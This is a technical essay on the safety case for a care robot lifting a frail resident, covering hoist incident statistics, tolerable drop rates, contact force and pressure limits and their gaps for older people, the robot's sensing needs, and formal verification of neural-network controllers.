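If one of the robot's arms rises early during a lift, the patient's shoulders leave the bed while her pelvis stays on it, bending and twisting her spine. Carers using a hoist stop after two inches to check the straps. The robot can pause at the same height, where a slip onto the mattress would probably do little harm. This pause is also the last good chance to notice that the catheter bag is still hooked to the bed.

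**Carry.** The robot can now tip over. Holding 50 kg half a metre in front of its body produces a moment of about 245 newton-metres, and braking sharply adds to it. If her foot catches on the bed rail during the turn, her leg acts as a lever and twists the knee or hip. An emergency stop would leave her hanging in mid-air. Safety standards often recommend such stops, but Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that stopping suddenly can injure a person whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance.

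When the robot lowers the patient into the wheelchair, the chair may have rolled, or her hand may lie between her thigh and the armrest. If her pelvis lands too far forward, she may look safely seated but slide out minutes later, after the robot has logged a success. The claim therefore needs to cover falls for a set period after the transfer.

When a robot lowers a patient into a seat, withdrawing its arms too early drops her the last few centimetres or tips her sideways. Withdrawing them while her back still presses on them drags her skin and clothing. One possible requirement is that the robot keep its arms in place until a sensor shows that the seat has supported most of her weight for two seconds.

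A patient can have a spasm at any stage. The hazard list in *Fuzzy Logic-Based Risk Assessment of a Parallel Robot for Elbow and Wrist Rehabilitation* includes a requirement that the machine withstand a spasm and still let someone free the patient's arm easily. Those two aims conflict in a transfer. Stiff robot arms keep hold of a patient who jerks but press harder on her, and softer ones may let her slip.

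### How often present methods cause harm

Hoists are the obvious comparison for the robot. NHS England searched its incident reports from 2011 to 2014 for the words "hoist" and "sling" and found 7,881. Reviewers read every report of death or severe harm and a sample of the rest. They found 15 falls from hoists, including one death and three severe injuries, and estimated that reading every report would have added about 20 more. The UK's medical device regulator received 78 reports over the same four years, with three deaths and nine severe injuries. Some incidents may appear in both sets. The recurring causes, most of which a care home could repeat with a robot, were too few carers, poor assessment of the patient, the wrong sling, badly fitted straps and confusion over who maintained the hoist.

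In the FDA's *TPLC* database, reports on hoists that do not run on mains power rose from 257 in 2021 to 438 in 2025, then to 1,459 in part of 2026. The 2026 jump probably owes more to changes in reporting than to hoists becoming more dangerous. About two thirds of these reports involve no injury or symptoms, but 480 involve a fall, 180 a fracture and 153 a head injury. In 525, the device or part of it came loose. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), a commercial compilation of FDA data, gives 38 deaths for the same type of hoist in the two years to June 2026, although its totals do not match the FDA's.

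Hoist parts can come loose without warning. The FDA describes a connector on some Baxter hoists that can seem latched, take the patient's weight and then release. Baxter linked it to three serious injuries and one death. A Hillrom ceiling hoist could come off its rail if a strap lock was not attached, and MedTech Dive reports 22 serious injuries and two deaths.

There is less data on manual transfers. *Design and User Evaluation of a Wheelchair Mounted Robotic Assisted Transfer Device* cites 770 wheelchair-related deaths reported to a US regulator between 1973 and 1987, of which 8.1% came from falls during transfers. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, said in reply to an information request that death records in England and Wales have no code for hoists. Between 2014 and 2020 it registered 39 deaths from falls while another person was carrying or supporting the deceased. It also registered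 between 3,339 and 5,207 deaths a year from unspecified falls, some of which could have happened during transfers.

### From harm figures to a tolerable rate

A natural target is that the robot should drop people no more often than a hoist does. To calculate the hoist's rate $r$, divide the true number of falls by the number of lifts:

$$r = \frac{n}{pN}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reported falls, $p$ is the fraction of falls that staff report and $N$ is the number of lifts. The available databases supply only $n$. NHS staff have had to report severe harm and death since 2010, but the scheme was otherwise largely voluntary (NHS England, *FOI Ceiling hoist failures*, 2019). Its replacement works in much the same way (NHS England, *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*). According to *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, reporting systems alone cannot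 establish the true rate of harm, although they do show which kinds of harm occur.

Some made-up but plausible numbers show how much this matters. The UK regulator's 78 reports come to about 20 a year. Suppose carers hoist between 20,000 and 100,000 people four times a day each, and staff report between 1% and 100% of falls. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 15,000 lifts or as low as 1 in 7.5 million, so a robot that drops one person in 100,000 transfers might be much safer than a hoist or much more dangerous.

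Ambulance services have better data because they count their journeys. *EMS Stretcher "Misadventures" in a Large, Urban EMS System* found 23 stretcher mishaps among 129,110 patients, or about 1 in 5,600. (The paper prints this as 0.018 per 1,000, but its counts give 0.18.) None of the patients was injured. We can learn little about hoists from this rate, but it shows how useful a denominator is. Robots can log every transfer automatically. A simple counter on each hoist, in care homes that record every fall, would allow a fair comparison between hoists and robots.

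Until then, the maker can work backwards from the yearly risk to one resident. If $q$ is the highest tolerable chance of her dying from a drop in a year, $m$ is her number of transfers and $f$ is the fraction of drops that kill, the highest tolerable drop rate is approximately

$$r_{\max} = \frac{q}{mf}$$

Four transfers a day make 1,460 a year. Three of the UK regulator's 78 reports involved a death, so take $f$, the chance that a drop is fatal, as 1 in 26. A drop rate of 1 in 100,000 would then give her roughly a 1 in 1,800 chance of dying from a drop each year. If society would accept a yearly risk of only 1 in 10,000, the robot could drop her at most once in about 560,000 transfers, a rate far harder to demonstrate in trials than 1 in 100,000.

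The weakest number here is $f$. Staff are more likely to report a death than a harmless slip, which makes $f$ look too high, but the resident may be frailer than the average person in those reports. The value of $q$ is a social choice, and her family might reasonably accept more risk from the robot if the only alternative is an exhausted carer lifting her alone.

### Leaving the lifting to a hoist

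A designer can avoid many of these hazards by having the robot operate an ordinary sling hoist. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *CART-MPC*, mounting a small robot arm on a powered wheelchair and adding motors and cameras to a hoist. The arm loops the sling's straps over the hooks on the hoist's bar, and the hoist takes the weight. They give the payload of an arm of this kind as 5.2 kg, so it cannot lift the resident or press on her with anywhere near the 500 newtons that a robot strong enough to carry her could exert.

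The arm and the bar take turns. At each turn, the software samples possible movements, uses a neural network to predict how the strap will bend, and chooses the movement that should bring the strap closest to being fastened. To measure closeness, Ye and colleagues borrowed the linking number from knot theory, which describes how far one curve winds around another:

$$L = \frac{1}{4\pi}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\mathbf{r}_{ij}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_i\times\mathbf{v}_j)}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_{ij}\rVert^3}$$

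Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ is one short step along the strap, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is one short step along the hook, and $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ runs from the start of the hook step to the start of the strap step. The value rises from about 0 to about 1 as the strap goes around the hook. Since the exact positions are known only in simulation, a second network estimates the value from camera images.

In simulation, the system fastened a single strap in 82% of attempts, compared with 54% when the bar was fixed. It fastened all four straps in 78% of trials, with up to three tries per strap. With the stiffest sling material, single-strap success fell to 48%. On a real hoist with a mannequin, the system fastened a single strap in 62% of 50 attempts.

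A 62% success rate at fastening straps is mostly an inconvenience, provided that the hoist never rises with a strap unfastened, though the same rate would be alarming for a robot carrying someone. The danger is a strap that seems secure but isn't, and Ye and colleagues report that their estimate can be falsely high when a strap is very close to the hook. A separate check therefore has to confirm that all four straps are secure before the lift. Load sensors on the hooks would help during the two-inch pause, but the Baxter connector could carry weight before it detached, so the check should also include the position of each loop.

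Using a hoist leaves much less to verify than lifting a moving body with a pair of robot arms. The maker no longer has to prove that a learned controller can balance the resident, and engineers already know how to test the hoist's strength. However, the claim must now account for the hoist's own failures, including wrong slings, loose parts and tipping, and for new ones caused by driving the hoist by motor while she hangs from it. Ye and colleagues assumed a passive patient with the sling already beneath her, and left the transfer to future work. If the sling is not there, someone still has to roll her over to fit it, with the same risks to her skin, limbs and catheter as when the robot slides its arms underneath.

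## Setting limits for force, pressure and body movement

A robot can check only whether a measured quantity is above or below a number, not whether it is holding someone gently. Engineers therefore have to set a handling limit for each hazard, a measurable bound beyond which they treat harm as possible. For the resident's transfer, the limits have to cover the force and pressure on her body, the drag on her skin, the angles of her joints and the shape of her spine. Force and pressure have published limits for different body regions, but these come from factories.

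### Limits for factory workers

ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which work next to people without a fence. A revision announced in February 2025 added its content to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) confirms that the contact limits did not change. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the limits in full.

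| Body region | Maximum force (N) | Maximum pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 |
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190–220 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 |
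| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 |

These values apply to sustained contact, such as clamping. They double for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. A robot fails if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit. Both limits are needed because an edge or corner can exceed the pressure limit with little force, while a broad, padded surface can overload the tissue under the skin even when the pressure on the skin is low.

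The two columns come from different sources. The pressures come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on each of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, steadily increasing the force until the pressure became painful. Thresholds varied widely. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of participants felt pain at 35 or less and another tenth only at 102 or more. The standard's pressure limits are the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so about three quarters of the participants would have felt some pain at the limit.

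The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, point out that nobody had verified them on people. When the Fraunhofer IFF research institute did so, its preliminary limits for blunt clamping were about 90 newtons on the lower back and 60 on the breastbone, less than half the values in the table. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, also report that a control group of ten people, tested with the same type of device as in Mainz, produced a pressure limit of 40 N/cm² on the abdomen, compared with 140 from Mainz. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* likewise found that pain began below the standard's limits. Some of the limits could therefore be two to three times too high, even for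 healthy workers.

### Who is missing from the data

These experiments included almost no care-home residents. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* recruited adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded anyone with diabetes, a past stroke, or heart, nervous-system or musculoskeletal disease, which would rule out a large share of residents. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men. The 37 participants in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* were aged 19 to 32. The Mainz project found that age made little difference, but its oldest participant was 66. According to its summary, the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

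A pain limit protects someone only if pain comes before injury. This is mostly true for healthy people under slow pressure. The Mainz team counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. For impacts, Behrens and Elkmann's slides suggest that injury starts at lower loads than pain, but those tests were preliminary and involved only a few people's arms and hands. Behrens and Elkmann also found injuries on MRI scans that a visual examination missed.

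For the resident, pain is less certain to come before injury. Osteoporosis lowers the force that breaks a rib without making the pressure hurt any sooner. Nerve damage from diabetes can stop her feeling pain, and dementia can stop her reporting it. Other residents will feel pain earlier than the healthy volunteers did. *Subjects with Knee Osteoarthritis Exhibit Widespread Hyperalgesia to Pressure and Cold* found heightened sensitivity at the knee and elsewhere. A single correction factor for frailty therefore can't be right for everyone, and a lower pain limit may still not prevent injury.

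Recent measurements on older people are scarce. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), 24 healthy older adults walked ten metres with a robot, either without touching it or while holding its wrist, linking arms with it or resting a forearm on it. The contact force was lowest when they linked arms, perhaps because several people were unsure where to put their arm and only pretended to touch the robot. Skin-conductance readings suggested slightly less stress when there was no contact. Participants could choose how firmly to touch the robot, so the forces are better evidence of what they found comfortable than of what a frail person can bear.

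The factory limits are also meant for accidental contact. Under DGUV's guidance, designers should keep contact to a minimum and give a trapped person a way to get free. One way is to release the robot's brakes, but a robot that did this while carrying the resident would drop her.

Some engineers working on care robots keep the factory approach but lower the limits. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that washes a person in bed. They took published pain thresholds of 100 newtons for the forearm and upper arm and 60 for the abdomen, and multiplied them by 0.35 to get limits of 35 and 21 newtons. The factor is a cautious choice that no experiment supports. One controller completed 102 of 140 tasks, but in only 79 of those did it also touch the right part of the body and stay within the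 force limits. The same limits would make lifting impossible, because holding up 50 kg with no contact above 35 newtons would take about 14 separate contacts.

### The same force at two pressures

Suppose one of the robot's forearms supports half of the resident's weight, about 245 newtons. (The arm under her back would probably carry more than half, because the trunk is heavier than the legs.) The average pressure is the force divided by the area of contact:

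$$p = \frac{F}{A}$$

If the forearm supports her over an area 30 cm long and 10 cm wide (300 square centimetres), the pressure is about 8 kPa, which could be comfortable. If the arm rolls so that only a strip 1 cm wide supports her (30 square centimetres), the pressure rises to about 82 kPa, with half her weight concentrated on a narrow ridge, perhaps across her shoulder blades.

Both holds get the same results under the factory limits. A force of 245 newtons exceeds every force limit in the table, so both holds fail, including the good one. Both pass the pressure limits, since 82 kPa is 8.2 N/cm² and the lowest limit is 110 N/cm². Two impacts that Behrens and Elkmann filmed on volunteers show how misleading force can be. One reached 928 newtons with a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. The other reached only 292 newtons, but the peak pressure was 366 N/cm²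 and the rating was 4.

Zanella and colleagues recommend adjusting the force limit to the contact area, since the tabulated forces assume an area of 1 square centimetre or less. This makes sense for a gripper that touches someone over 2 square centimetres. But for a robot's forearm touching the lower back over 300 square centimetres, the adjusted limit would be 63,000 newtons, the weight of more than six tonnes. Robots that carry people therefore still need a force limit, with a value chosen for that task.

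Engineers could estimate that value from the surfaces that already support her. If a wheelchair cushion bears 37 kg of her weight over 1,000 square centimetres, the average pressure is about 3.6 kPa, and she may sit on it for hours. By comparison, a forearm pressing at 8 kPa for a minute seems reasonable, but 82 kPa does not. This argument relies on analogy and average pressures. The peak over a bony point such as the spine could be several times higher, so engineers would still have to measure the pressure under people of her build.

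### Time and drag on the skin

The factory table has one value for all contact longer than half a second, whether it lasts a second or an hour. Skin and muscle can tolerate a high pressure briefly but may break down under a much lower one that lasts for hours. Clinicians often quote 32 mmHg, about 4 kPa, as the pressure that closes small blood vessels. That figure goes back to measurements in healthy people's fingertips in 1930, so it doesn't establish a sharp limit for an older person's back. Both of the forearm's pressures exceed it, as do the pressures under many people when they sit.

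Four one-minute transfers a day add little to the hours she spends in bed and in the chair. The danger is that the robot stops halfway and holds her for 20 minutes until help arrives. The handling limits should therefore include a maximum holding time, and the claim should assume that a carer can get her down within that time.

Shear is harder to limit. When the forearm tilts by an angle $\theta$, part of her weight pulls along it:

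$$F_{\text{shear}} = W\sin\theta$$

At 10 degrees, with $W$ at 245 newtons, the pull is about 43 newtons. Friction transmits this pull through her clothing to her skin. The friction coefficient of at least 0.3 that helps keep her from falling also lets the robot pull harder on her skin. A slippery sleeve on the arm would protect her skin but make a drop more likely. This conflict can be avoided while the arm slides underneath her, because she cannot fall yet. If 100 newtons of her weight rest on the arm and the coefficient is 0.3, the drag is 30 newtons. Pressing the arm down into the mattress reduces the weight on it and therefore the drag.

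There is no agreed figure for the drag that tears an 85-year-old's skin. Age, medicines, moisture and earlier injuries all affect it, so any limit would be a convention. Standards may start to set separate limits for this kind of contact. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts, sets one group of limits for sustained or trapping contact and another for sliding contact, which combines pressure with shear. It covers the body only up to the shoulders.

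Edges matter even more when the person cannot move away. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) cites tissue experiments in which sharp or edged contact damaged clamped skin even within the ISO limits. When the contact was free, it took impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher to cause critical skin injuries. A resident lying between the robot's forearm and the mattress, or between its two arms, is much closer to the clamped case. The paper's own framework limits the robot's energy instead of its force.

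### Joints and spine

A joint limit is an angle. He and colleagues calculate the room left at each of the simulated patient's joints as

$$D = \min(q - q_{\min},\; q_{\max} - q)$$

where $q$ is the current angle and $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the ends of its range. The formula is simple, but the range has to be hers. In the figures that Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, collected for the shoulder, the ball-and-socket joint allows about 90 degrees of elevation and the shoulder blade adds up to 60. Suppose a stroke has left the resident able to raise her arm only 70 degrees. If the robot pushes it to 80, software using the average range calculates that 70 degrees remain, when the arm is already 10 degrees past its limit.

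Peiros and colleagues argue that models based on averages fail the people who most need help, since conditions such as muscular dystrophy change both the range and the pattern of movement. Carers don't need a model because they can feel resistance rise as a joint nears the end of its range. Peiros and colleagues want robots to learn the same skill, and cite fractures and skin damage from robotic leg braces as a known risk. During a lift, however, the robot would have to detect a small rise in resistance while supporting the person's whole body.

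Measuring her range of movement beforehand is the safer option. Ravenberg, Belli and colleagues built a system that maps a person's discomfort: a robot moves the person's shoulder, and the person presses a button when the movement becomes uncomfortable. They tested it on 10 healthy people. Someone with advanced dementia might not press the button, but a physiotherapist could move her joints by hand and enter the limits in her care record.

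The spine needs at least two limits, one for twisting and one for sagging between the robot's arms. A clinician could set the twist limit at 15 degrees, but the number would be a matter of judgement unless the resident had an injury with specific medical instructions. Software can check the twist by comparing the line between the resident's shoulders with the line across her pelvis. If her pelvis is level, her shoulders are 35 cm apart and one is 6 cm higher than the other, her trunk is twisted by about 10 degrees. If the camera misjudges the height of each shoulder by 2 cm, in opposite directions, the true twist could be almost 17 degrees, which is over the limit.

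### Margins for uncertain measurements

The safety margin that Pagliarani and colleagues define for force, $1 - F/F_{\max}$, works for pressure too. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers set limits of 300 newtons and 20 kPa for support under the resident's back. The force margin is 0.18 with either hold, but the pressure margin is 0.59 with the broad hold and −3.1 with the narrow one. The robot should act on the smallest margin, because exceeding any limit can hurt her.

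The robot also has to predict the margin before it moves, and the prediction may be wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore suggest using a cautious lower estimate, $L_\alpha$, for the smallest margin that an action will produce. In validation trials, the actual smallest margin should fall below $L_\alpha$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The robot chooses an action only if $L_\alpha$ is positive, and otherwise switches to a fallback.

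For example, suppose the robot predicts a peak force of 245 newtons, the prediction error follows a bell curve, and $\alpha$ is 5%. If the standard deviation is 30 newtons, the cautious estimate of the force is about 294 newtons, so the margin is just positive and the lift may start. If the standard deviation is 40 newtons, the cautious estimate is about 311 newtons and the robot must not start, even though the predicted peak force is the same.

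But 5% is a weak standard for patient handling. A robot that always worked at the edge of this rule could exceed the force limit in one movement out of 20. Reducing that to 1 in 100,000 with the same limit would require a standard deviation below 13 newtons. The bell curve is also least reliable at such extremes, where coughs and spasms matter most.

### What the robot has to feel

Each limit is useful only if the robot can measure the quantity or someone can ensure in advance that it stays within bounds. The last column shows what AIREC's learned controller receives.

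| Limit | Where the number comes from | Sensing needed | AIREC's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Literature review for workers; no value for carrying | Torque sensors in the joints, or force sensors in the arms | Joint torques |
| Pressure | Pain tests on healthy people | A fine grid of pressure cells on every surface that touches her | None |
| Holding time | Clinical judgement | The same grid and a clock | None |
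| Drag on skin | No agreed number | Sensors for sideways force and slip | None |
| Joint angles | Population averages, or her own examination | Tracking of every limb, and a measure of resistance | Five points on her shoulders, waist and thighs |
| Twist and sag of the spine | Clinical judgement | Positions of her head, shoulders and pelvis | The same five points, with none on her head |

Joint torques alone cannot reveal the pressure. Suppose the forearm supports 245 newtons at a single point 40 cm from a joint. The torque at that joint is 98 newton-metres. If she rests on two points instead, with half the load at 30 cm and half at 50 cm, the total force and the torque are the same. Torque sensors in more joints would give a better estimate of the overall force, but not of how it spreads over her skin, so the comfortable hold and the one on a narrow ridge can produce identical readings.

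The robot can also miss a small force while it carries a large load. If it estimates a load of about 250 newtons on its arm to within 10%, the error can reach about 25 newtons, so it could fail to detect a finger trapped with a force of 15 newtons. A camera may not help, because the robot holds the person from underneath, where the body blocks the view.

Touch sensors along the arms, like those on RIBA, can locate the contact, but large sensor cells can understate the pressure. If one cell covers 25 square centimetres and a hard edge presses on 1 square centimetre of it with 100 newtons, the cell registers an average of 4 N/cm² when the true pressure there is 100 N/cm². Infrequent readings could also miss a brief peak in force. Under DGUV's guidance, testers should record contact forces at least 1,000 times a second, while AIREC's network receives new readings only 30 times a second. A humanoid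 that holds a patient against its chest also needs sensors there.

A robot without touch sensing over its whole body cannot detect where it is touching the resident, how concentrated the load is, whether a catheter lies under its arm or whether her skin is starting to drag. Its makers can partly compensate by giving it broad, soft forearms with no edges, which spread the load, and by measuring the pressure under them in advance with sensor film. The pressure limit then relies on the assumption that the padding and her position match those in the tests. A carer can check the padding before the lift, but once the arms are underneath her, nobody can see how she is lying on them.

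## Proving properties of a learned controller

Once the handling limits are numbers, engineers can ask whether the controller could ever break one. AIREC's network takes in more than 100 numbers at a time, and even a billion simulated transfers would cover only a tiny share of their combinations. Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that a property holds in every case a model allows. For a neural network $f$, the basic statement is

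$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where $X$ is a set of inputs, such as all readings within 2 cm of the resident's expected position, and $Y$ is the set of permitted outputs.

Some properties of this kind are true but hardly worth proving. AIREC's software already caps the size of each command, so a proof that the network's output stays below the cap adds nothing. A useful property limits what the network may output in a given situation. For example, the network should never lower the arm under the resident's thighs when her pelvis is more than 3 cm below her shoulders, because that would help her slide out feet first.

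### Bounding a network's output

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how such a proof works:

$$y = \text{relu}(2x+1) + 2\,\text{relu}(0.5-x)$$

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose $x$ can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and $y$ must never exceed 2.2. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one operation at a time.

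| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{relu}(2x+1)$ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| $2\,\text{relu}(0.5-x)$ | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| $y$ | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The bounds are correct, since $y$ stays between 1.6 and 2.4, but the method cannot prove the property because 2.4 is above the limit. The property still holds by a comfortable margin. Both expressions inside the relu functions are positive over this range of $x$, so $y = (2x+1) + (1-2x) = 2$ throughout. Interval arithmetic got 2.4 by adding the highest value of the first term, at $x = 0.2$, to the highest value of the second, at $x = 0$. But $x$ cannot have both values at once, so a failed proof is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

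One remedy is to split the range. Interval arithmetic gives 1.8 to 2.2 both for $x$ from 0 to 0.1 and for $x$ from 0.1 to 0.2, so these two easy calculations prove the property that a single calculation over the whole range could not. The other remedy is to bound each unit by straight lines in $x$ instead of by fixed numbers. The $2x$ and the $-2x$ then cancel, and the bound is exactly 2 without any splitting. The best current tools are based on this second method, called linear bound propagation.

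### What an exact answer costs

This example was easy because neither unit switched off. If $x$ can go up to 0.8, the second unit switches off at $x = 0.5$, and from there $y = 2x+1$, which reaches 2.6 at $x = 0.8$. The property no longer holds, and $x = 0.7$ is a counterexample because it gives $y = 2.4$, above the limit of 2.2. Given enough time, an exact method either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

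Verification can take a long time because each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 30 undecided units, there are more than a billion. The problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Splitting the inputs instead doesn't help much when there are many of them. Halving the range of each of 105 inputs, three for each of AIREC's 35 controlled movements, would produce about $4 \times 10^{31}$ boxes.

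In practice, tools use branch and bound. They first calculate bounds that take little compute, split the problem only where those bounds are too loose, and drop each piece as soon as they have proved it. This works far better than the worst case suggests. One standard set of problems concerns small networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original verification took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

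### From one command to the whole movement

Even a perfect bound on the network's output covers only one command. Whether the resident stays on the robot's arms depends on thousands of commands, each of which changes the network's next input. To prove that the resident will stay there, a tool has to analyse the network, the robot and the resident's body together as a closed loop.

Reachability analysis proves a property step by step. It starts with a set of possible states, for example every position the resident might be lying in. It bounds all the commands the network could issue from those states, then uses the equations of motion to bound all the states that could follow, and repeats. If no set contains a forbidden state, the property is proved for the period those steps cover.

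The sets tend to grow too fast. Suppose the resident's tilt is between −2 and 2 degrees, and the controller corrects half of it at each step. The true tilt is then within 1 degree after one step and within 0.002 degrees after ten. But a tool that bounds the tilt and the correction separately allows a tilt of 2 degrees together with a correction of 1 degree in the wrong direction. Its bound rises to 3 degrees after one step and about 115 degrees after ten steps, which take a third of a second at AIREC's rate. The cause is the same as in the small network, where interval arithmetic ignored that both terms depended on the same $x$. Better tools track such dependencies, though never perfectly.

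The model of the control loop also has to match how the robot runs. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, three tools proved that a neural network controller brings a pendulum into a permitted range in time. They modelled the controller as issuing a command every twentieth of a second and holding it in between. A fourth tool modelled it as correcting the pendulum continuously, and found that the same network fails.

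### Certificates, and networks that are stable by design

A certificate avoids following the movement through time. The engineers look for a function of the state that has a useful property at every single step, and one-step properties are much easier to check. To keep the resident's tilt within 10 degrees, they could use a barrier function $h = 10 - |\text{tilt}|$, which is positive while the tilt is within the limit, and prove that

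$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

for every permitted state $x_t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If this holds and she starts within the limit, she stays within it for as long as the model applies. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a tilt of 8 degrees, $h$ is 2 and can fall to no less than 1.8, so the next command can increase the tilt by at most 0.2 degrees. (A separate safety layer can enforce the same condition while the robot is running.)

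A Lyapunov function, by contrast, shows that the system must approach its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the controller that corrects half the tilt at each step, the square of the tilt works because it drops to a quarter of its value each time. However, stability doesn't guarantee safety, because a robot could settle into a posture that crushes the resident's ribs.

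Engineers often train a second network to act as the certificate and then try to verify it. In VNN-COMP's set of 12 safety certificates for control tasks, six held and six failed. Without verification, an engineer might have trusted the six that failed.

Another approach is to build the controller so that it cannot be unstable. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, a 2020 paper, adds a final stage that adjusts the network's output until a known Lyapunov function decreases fast enough. This works for any network, but only if the engineers already have the Lyapunov function. Recurrent equilibrium networks, which *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies to flying robots, build in contraction, the property that two runs of the network on the same inputs converge wherever they start:

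$$\lVert x_t - x'_t \rVert \le C\lambda^t\,\lVert x_0 - x'_0 \rVert, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

Here $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the network's internal states in the two runs, and $C$ and $\lambda$ are constants. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper conditions for other kinds of recurrent networks to have this property.

A stable network connected to a stable robot can still produce an unstable combination, just as a microphone and a loudspeaker can squeal when the microphone picks up the speaker's sound. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by leaving an ordinary stabilising controller in charge and giving the network only the surprises, which are the differences between a model's predictions and the sensor measurements. If the model were perfect, the network's commands could not feed back into its own inputs, so training could not make the loop unstable.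 With an imperfect model, the guarantee depends on the size of the model's errors. For a robot holding a person, most of the surprises would come from the person, whose reactions depend on what the robot does.

### What the tools could solve in 2026

Two annual competitions show how large a problem the tools can handle. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own, and the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP covers networks in a closed loop. The table gives selected results for networks on their own (Ladner and colleagues) and in closed loops (Sasaki and colleagues).

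| Problem | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with small changes to the pixels | 138 million parameters | The winning tool proved all 18 properties |
| Small vision transformers, with small changes to the pixels | About 70,000 parameters | The winning tool proved 123 of 200 |
| Lyapunov certificates for a drone moving in a vertical plane | 275 parameters, 6 inputs | Two tools settled all 80 cases |
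| Quadrotor in a closed loop for 5 seconds | 3 layers of 64 units, 12 state variables | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking in a closed loop for 40 seconds | 2 layers of 256 units, 4 state variables | Unsolved |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The classifier is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, yet the winning tool failed more often on the transformers. The kind of arithmetic in the network, the size of the input set and the training method all matter. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a small robot had to drive around an obstacle, and the designers supplied two networks, one trained in the standard way and the other trained on whole sets of inputs at once. The same tool took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. A maker that wants a proof should plan for it before training the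 controller.

The closed-loop problems are much smaller. Their networks have at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers, and no system has more than 12 state variables. In the quadrotor problem, the starting positions and speeds vary, but the starting angles are all exactly zero. A third tool could prove the property only with starting ranges a hundred times smaller. The docking problem has simple physics but remains unsolved because the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. A sensible rule for lowering the resident would also tie speed to distance, because she should descend more slowly as she nears the seat.

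The tools for isolated networks are improving well. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding tool. The closed-loop results have barely changed since 2025, except that one tool ran faster.

Proofs reported by these tools also deserve some suspicion. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That may be correct, but the designers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT was wrong ten times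 elsewhere. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while a robot's computer rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that separate software can check. A care robot's maker should want the same, because a certification body could then check the proof without trusting the tool.

### Why a transfer is harder

AIREC's network has 896 hidden units in three layers, which is within the range of the closed-loop problems. The main obstacles are the size of the system it controls and the number of commands a task takes. The simulated person in the work by Miller and colleagues has 15 joints, and the robot has 35. With a position and a speed for each joint, that makes about 100 state variables, compared with 12 for the quadrotor. A one-minute transfer takes 1,800 commands, while the quadrotor proof covers 50.

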